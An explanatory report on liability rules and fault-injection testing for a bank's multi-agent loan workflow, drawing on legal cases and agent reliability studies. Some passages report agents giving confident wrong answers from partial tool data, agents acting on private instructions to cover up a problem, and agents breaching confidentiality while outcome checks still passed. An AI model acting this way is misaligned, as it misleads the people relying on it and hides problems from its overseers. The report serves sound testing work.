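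Reid and colleagues suggest that the dispute procedure name the arbitrators and the standard of evidence in advance. Otherwise, each principal may insist that its own agent acted correctly, and recovery may stall. The agreement should also specify which attribution rule applies and what happens if a log is missing. One option is to presume that an organisation was at fault if it cannot produce its own log. This gives each side a reason to keep good records, but it can be harsh on a small firm whose storage failed for unrelated reasons.

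When no single step was decisive in causing harm, the organisations need a separate rule for dividing the loss, such as fixed shares. The bank and the vendor might split it 70 to 30, up to a cap. The split would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would probably cost less than arguing over a cause that nobody can isolate.

### Liability law and dispute schemes

An AI agent has no legal personality and owns nothing, so any claim has to be made against a person or organisation. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

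Contract law generally treats a deal made by software as binding on whoever used it. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting, also from 2024, attributes a system's action according to the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. An optional rule protects that person from actions they could not reasonably have expected, but only if the other side knew or should have known this. The rule would probably not help the buyer with the outdated spending limit, because the seller knew nothing of the change. The model law takes effect only in countries that adopt it.

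A Singapore case shows why an agreement should state when a party may reverse a transaction. In 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had broken its contract, because its terms made completed orders irreversible. Because the programs had no knowledge of their own, the majority examined what the programmer had known and intended to decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake.

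Customers who suffer harm do not always have to work out which company caused it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be sound. Good logs would help a company rebut such a presumption.

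The directive would not help much in the loan chain, because it covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses. It also does not compensate businesses for their own losses. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025, which leaves most such claims to contracts and national law.

Data breaches follow a different rule. Under the GDPR, an applicant whose data the vendor exposed can claim full compensation from any controller or processor that bears responsibility for the harm. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares from them. The applicant gets paid without matching up two companies' logs, and the companies, which have the records, settle the dispute about causes between themselves.

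A contract can shift costs from the bank to the vendor, but the bank keeps its regulatory duties. Under DORA, a bank that relies on a technology supplier remains fully responsible for complying with the law. In the sanctions example, the vendor might reimburse the bank for a fine, if national law allows it, but the bank would still have broken the rules.

Disputes over agents' purchases mostly have to go through schemes designed for people. Card chargebacks let a buyer reverse a payment in cases of fraud, or when goods never arrived or did not match their description. The server purchase fits none of these, because the right hardware arrived at the agreed price. Consumers in the EU have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases and from consumer loans, but businesses have no such general right.

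Newer payment systems focus on recording evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, records a buyer's instructions and approvals in signed "mandates". A mandate could prove that the buyer had authorised its agent to spend $20,000. If the buyer had since halved that limit, the mandate would not show the change unless the seller also checked whether it was still valid.

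## Testing whether the arrangements work

The bank now has checks, holds, escalation routes and a contract with its vendor, but it can't know whether they work together until something fails. It is better to cause a failure on purpose, using simulated money, than to wait for a real one.

Testing each agent alone would miss many of the problems described so far. With the outdated sanctions list, for example, every agent would have passed its own test, because the problem was in the handoffs. These tests also use input the tester prepared, which may be cleaner than what the previous agent sends.

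Before testing the whole workflow, the bank has to write down what each agent should do when something goes wrong. *FLARE* (2026), which describes a testing method for multi-agent systems, points out that developers usually scatter agent definitions across prompts, descriptions, code comments and configuration files.

### A test procedure

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately and observing how the system responds. Netflix pioneered a form of it called chaos engineering, and *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025) proposed applying it to teams of language-model agents. The bank could proceed as follows:

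1. Build a copy of the workflow with simulated payments and letters.
2. Run test applications with known correct outcomes.
3. Run the same applications again, with one fault in each.
4. Confirm that each fault took effect.
5. Record whether the workflow detected, reported, escalated, resolved and undid the problem, and how long each stage took.

| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
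| Late reply | Delay the screening result by 15 minutes | The orchestrator holds the payment and alerts staff when the time limit passes |
| Malformed message | Remove the list's date from a screening result | The orchestrator rejects the result and asks for a new one |
| Plausible false result | Change a monthly income from €2,400 to €4,200 | The comparison with the account statement fails, and the application waits |
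| Contradiction | Give two agents different dates of birth | The case's owner obtains a new document, and every agent receives the right date |
| Absent reviewer | Leave an escalated case unanswered | The hold continues, and a deputy receives the case at the deadline |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists expected responses to similar faults. But if the bank's checks work, most of these tests will end before there is anything to undo. The bank therefore has to switch off the income comparison in some runs so that a simulated loan goes out and somebody has to recover it.

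The fourth step matters because an injected fault may have no effect. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports 2,100 runs with a scheduled fault, but in 118 of them the agent never made the tool call that would have triggered it. In another 84 runs, a fault meant to truncate data changed nothing. A tester who counted these runs as successful recoveries would overestimate how well the agents handle faults.

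Running each application without a fault shows whether it would have failed anyway. The bank can then follow the faulted runs through each stage. These results for 100 injected contradictions are invented:

| Stage | Runs that got this far | Share of previous stage | Median time for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault took effect | 96 | 96% | – |
| Detected | 84 | 88% | 20 seconds |
| Reported to every affected agent | 80 | 95% | 5 seconds |
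| Escalated to the right person | 76 | 95% | 1 minute |
| Resolved correctly | 72 | 95% | 3 hours |
| Undone completely | 54 | 75% | 20 minutes |

The workflow recovered fully in 54 of 96 runs, or 56%. The bank could not learn from that figure alone that its weakest stage is undoing the damage. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, with separate measures of how often a system reacts to a fault, repairs it and completes the task. The bank should also look at the slowest runs, because some could miss a reporting deadline even though the median is three hours.

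The bank should base these counts on logs and known answers where it can. Kaynar and colleagues found that two model judges agreed on 67% of runs when they classified an agent's behaviour, but on 94% when they compared its final answer with the correct one. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults and produces matching logs of the normal and faulted runs, though users have to compare the logs themselves. The bank can also use these runs to test attribution, because it knows which fault it injected. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses injected faults this way.

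### How many runs a test needs

If an agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the bank needs enough error-free runs to make this chance 5% or less:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

| Error rate to rule out | Runs needed with no errors | Runs needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
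| 2% | 150 | 240 |
| 1.9% (document reading) | 160 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.033% (payment) | 9,100 | 14,400 |

A test that allows no errors will also reject many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 1%, half the 2% limit, would get through 150 runs without an error only 22% of the time. The bank should therefore plan for more runs than the minimum and decide beforehand how many errors it will allow.

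Testing all the agents together is inefficient when their error tolerances differ. If the bank runs 160 complete applications without an error, it has shown that the document-reading agent meets its tolerance. For the payment agent, the same runs rule out only error rates above 1.9%, which is more than 50 times its tolerance. The bank can instead run the payment step alone 9,100 times with simulated transfers and use a few hundred complete applications to test the handoffs.

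A safeguard can reduce the number of test runs needed. If an ordinary program reliably blocks 80% of wrong payments, the agent itself can be allowed an error rate of up to 0.165%, which takes about 1,800 error-free runs to confirm. The bank then has to test the safeguard as well.

Each kind of fault also needs its own test runs. Showing that the workflow mishandles fewer than 2% of late replies takes about 150 runs with late replies, so testing all five faults in the table takes about 750 runs.

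These figures assume that runs are independent, but Gupta (2026) warns in *ReliabilityBench* that repeated runs of the same task are often correlated. If the bank ran 30 applications five times each without an error, it would have 150 results. But if errors depend mainly on the application, only 30 of those results would be independent. The bank could then rule out only error rates above 9.5%, whereas 150 independent results would rule out rates above 2%.

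### Why a new model restarts the count

Earlier runs tested the old model, and a new one may respond quite differently to the same fault. Jia and colleagues tested a system in which a judge agent checks another agent's answers to questions about tables. They told the judge to trust the other agent unconditionally and planted errors in that agent's reasoning. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still solved 70.6% of the tasks it had solved without faults. With GPT-5, it solved only 6.3%, although GPT-5 had been more accurate without faults. GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction more strictly, so it rarely challenged the errors.

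After a restart, the full 9,100 runs take more than 18 days at 500 test payments a day. If the supplier updated the model every two weeks, the bank would never finish. The bank's contract should require the supplier to give advance notice of updates and keep the old version available during testing. The bank can reuse its test cases, and a short test can still catch a bad update. If a new version made errors in 2% of cases, 150 runs would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one error.

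### Planting errors for human reviewers

A seeded error is a known error that the bank places among a reviewer's real cases. It lets the bank measure the share of errors that reviewers miss, which the escalation rule needs. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors. They miss 25%, although with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 37%. If they also found 30 real errors, then

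estimated number of real errors = 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

About ten real errors probably got past them.

This estimate holds only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so copies of past mistakes work better than invented ones. Seeded errors should also be rare, because reviewers who find an error in every second case will start to expect them. Staff should know that the bank plants errors, but not when. The orchestrator needs a separate list of the seeded cases so that it can remove them before any agent acts on them, because a missed one could lead to a real payment.

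The bank has to run this test under a normal workload. At the miss rates assumed earlier for light and heavy loads, reviewers would catch 45 of 50 seeded errors on a quiet day and only 30 on a busy one. A bank that tested only on a quiet day would rely too much on its reviewers.

Agents need testing at normal volume too. When the bank tests one loan application at a time, no two loans compete for the same budget, no queue forms at the screening agent, and retries cannot overload it. Error-free runs in these conditions are weak evidence that the agents will work at normal volume.

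### Correct outcomes that hide bad conduct

A workflow can produce the right final record even when an agent has broken its instructions. Shekkizhar and colleagues had a vendor's agent and a customer's agent settle a claim over service outages. Both filed a credit of $24,000 and an amended uptime guarantee of 99.95%. The settlement passed all ten outcome checks, five for each side. The checks covered matters such as the size of the credit, the vendor's authority to grant it and whether the two records agreed, but not confidentiality.

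The vendor's agent refused a credit by citing the finding that the customer's own traffic had caused one of the incidents. A separate judge that read the messages gave the agent a disclosure score of 4 out of 10. The researchers do not say which end of the scale is better, but a seller's agent that revealed the lowest price its principal would accept scored 9, so higher scores probably mean worse breaches.

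One score for the whole team cannot capture this, because the same act may be right for one agent and wrong for another. A negotiating agent is doing its job when it hides its principal's price limit, but a release agent is failing at its job if it hides a malicious package from a security check. In the loan chain, the screening agent should not tell the letter agent that it suspects money laundering, but the document-reading agent should report a blurred scan.

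The bank therefore has to compare each agent's messages and actions with what its principal told it to do and to keep secret. It also has to check that those instructions comply with the law and the rules of the workflow, since some agents in the study had private instructions to cover up a problem.

Team scores can also depend too heavily on the agent that writes the final document. In the study's legal tasks, replacing the lead agent changed the score, but replacing the specialists made no consistent difference. One lead agent contacted neither of the other two agents on its team and still scored 0.87 out of 1 for its review of an employee handbook.

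### What fault-injection studies have found

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on messages between agents. It compares three layouts. In two, the evidence a worker agent gathered could reach the final decision by only one route. The third also sent that evidence directly to the agent that made the decision.

| Study | What the researchers tested | How often systems recovered | Main limits |
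|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Lost, late, partial, outdated and altered messages; 100 tasks, three models | About 20% of tasks succeeded: 53% with a second route, 3% without | One agent framework; no reviewers |
| Jia and colleagues | 15 faults in prompts, outputs and message routing; three systems, two models | From 0% to over 90% of tasks solved without faults, depending on the fault | One run per task; no reviewers |
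| Kaynar and colleagues | Nine kinds of tool failure; 30 tasks, four models | 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model | Single agents |
| Gupta | Timeouts, rate limits and faulty data; 20 tasks | 81% of faults for a simple agent, 67% for one that reflects on its failures | Single agents; only 99 faults; older models |

These recovery rates are not comparable, because some count tasks and others count faults. The test software can also affect them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, each fault clears by default with a probability of 30% on the first attempt, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. An agent that simply keeps retrying will therefore clear an average of 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 89.5% of faults within three attempts, however capable it is.

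Faults are hardest for agents to notice when the faulty data looks plausible. In *AgentCheck* (2026), agents passed about nine in ten tests with failed tool calls but fewer than half of those with poor-quality data. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38% of runs where a tool returned only part of the data. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of half the rows, when the correct figure was $48,750. When a tool denied access, most agents reported that they could not finish.

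Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern between agents. Of the failures caused by partial messages, 76% gave no immediate sign of trouble, while failures from a lost or late final handoff were always immediately visible. Yet losing that handoff nearly always made the task fail when the evidence had only one route. The bank should therefore devote extra runs to plausible false results, but noticing a fault doesn't mean the workflow will recover from it.

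A second route helps only if it carries correct information. Adding one raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the final handoff was lost, but by less than one point when the fault occurred before the routes split. Having the vendor send its screening result to both the orchestrator and the payment program would protect the bank against a lost message but not against an outdated sanctions list.

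Bigger models do not reliably help. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger of two related models lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the second route rescued 19% to 27%.

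Targeted protections did better. When Zhou and colleagues sent lost messages again and suppressed duplicates, success in those tests rose from 0% to 100%. Checking evidence and fetching it again fixed partial messages unless the same fault affected every replacement. In one set of tests with a second route, every task succeeded, but in 97% of the runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence along the way.

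### From simulation to real loans

Fault injection shows how a workflow responds to a fault, but not how often the fault occurs. The bank has to get the frequency from its own logs:

failures per application = frequency of the fault × share of cases mishandled

If one application in 200 gets a late reply and the workflow mishandles 4% of these, late replies cause one failure in every 5,000 applications.

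The simulated parts of a test can also mislead. Kaynar and colleagues argue that prewritten error messages do not reproduce what agents encounter in practice, so they used real files and databases. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) added tests in which a live model chose the tools, though the tools stayed local. In a loan chain, the vendor's test system may lack the old data and heavy traffic of its live system. The bank can alter messages at its own boundary, but it needs the vendor's agreement to cause faults inside the screening agent.

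The experiments largely leave people out, although *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that almost half of multi-agent applications run fewer than five steps before a person evaluates the work. A competent reviewer might catch many of the errors that caused failures in the studies, but an overloaded one might not.

The bank can narrow the gap in stages. After the simulated tests, it can run the agents on copies of real applications while staff make the actual decisions. It can then let the agents handle a small share of live loans, with a person approving each payment. Even at this stage, the bank can safely inject some faults, such as a short delay in a screening reply, but it should never put a false income into a real application. It should also turn each real failure into a new test case, since the failure may reveal a fault nobody thought to inject.
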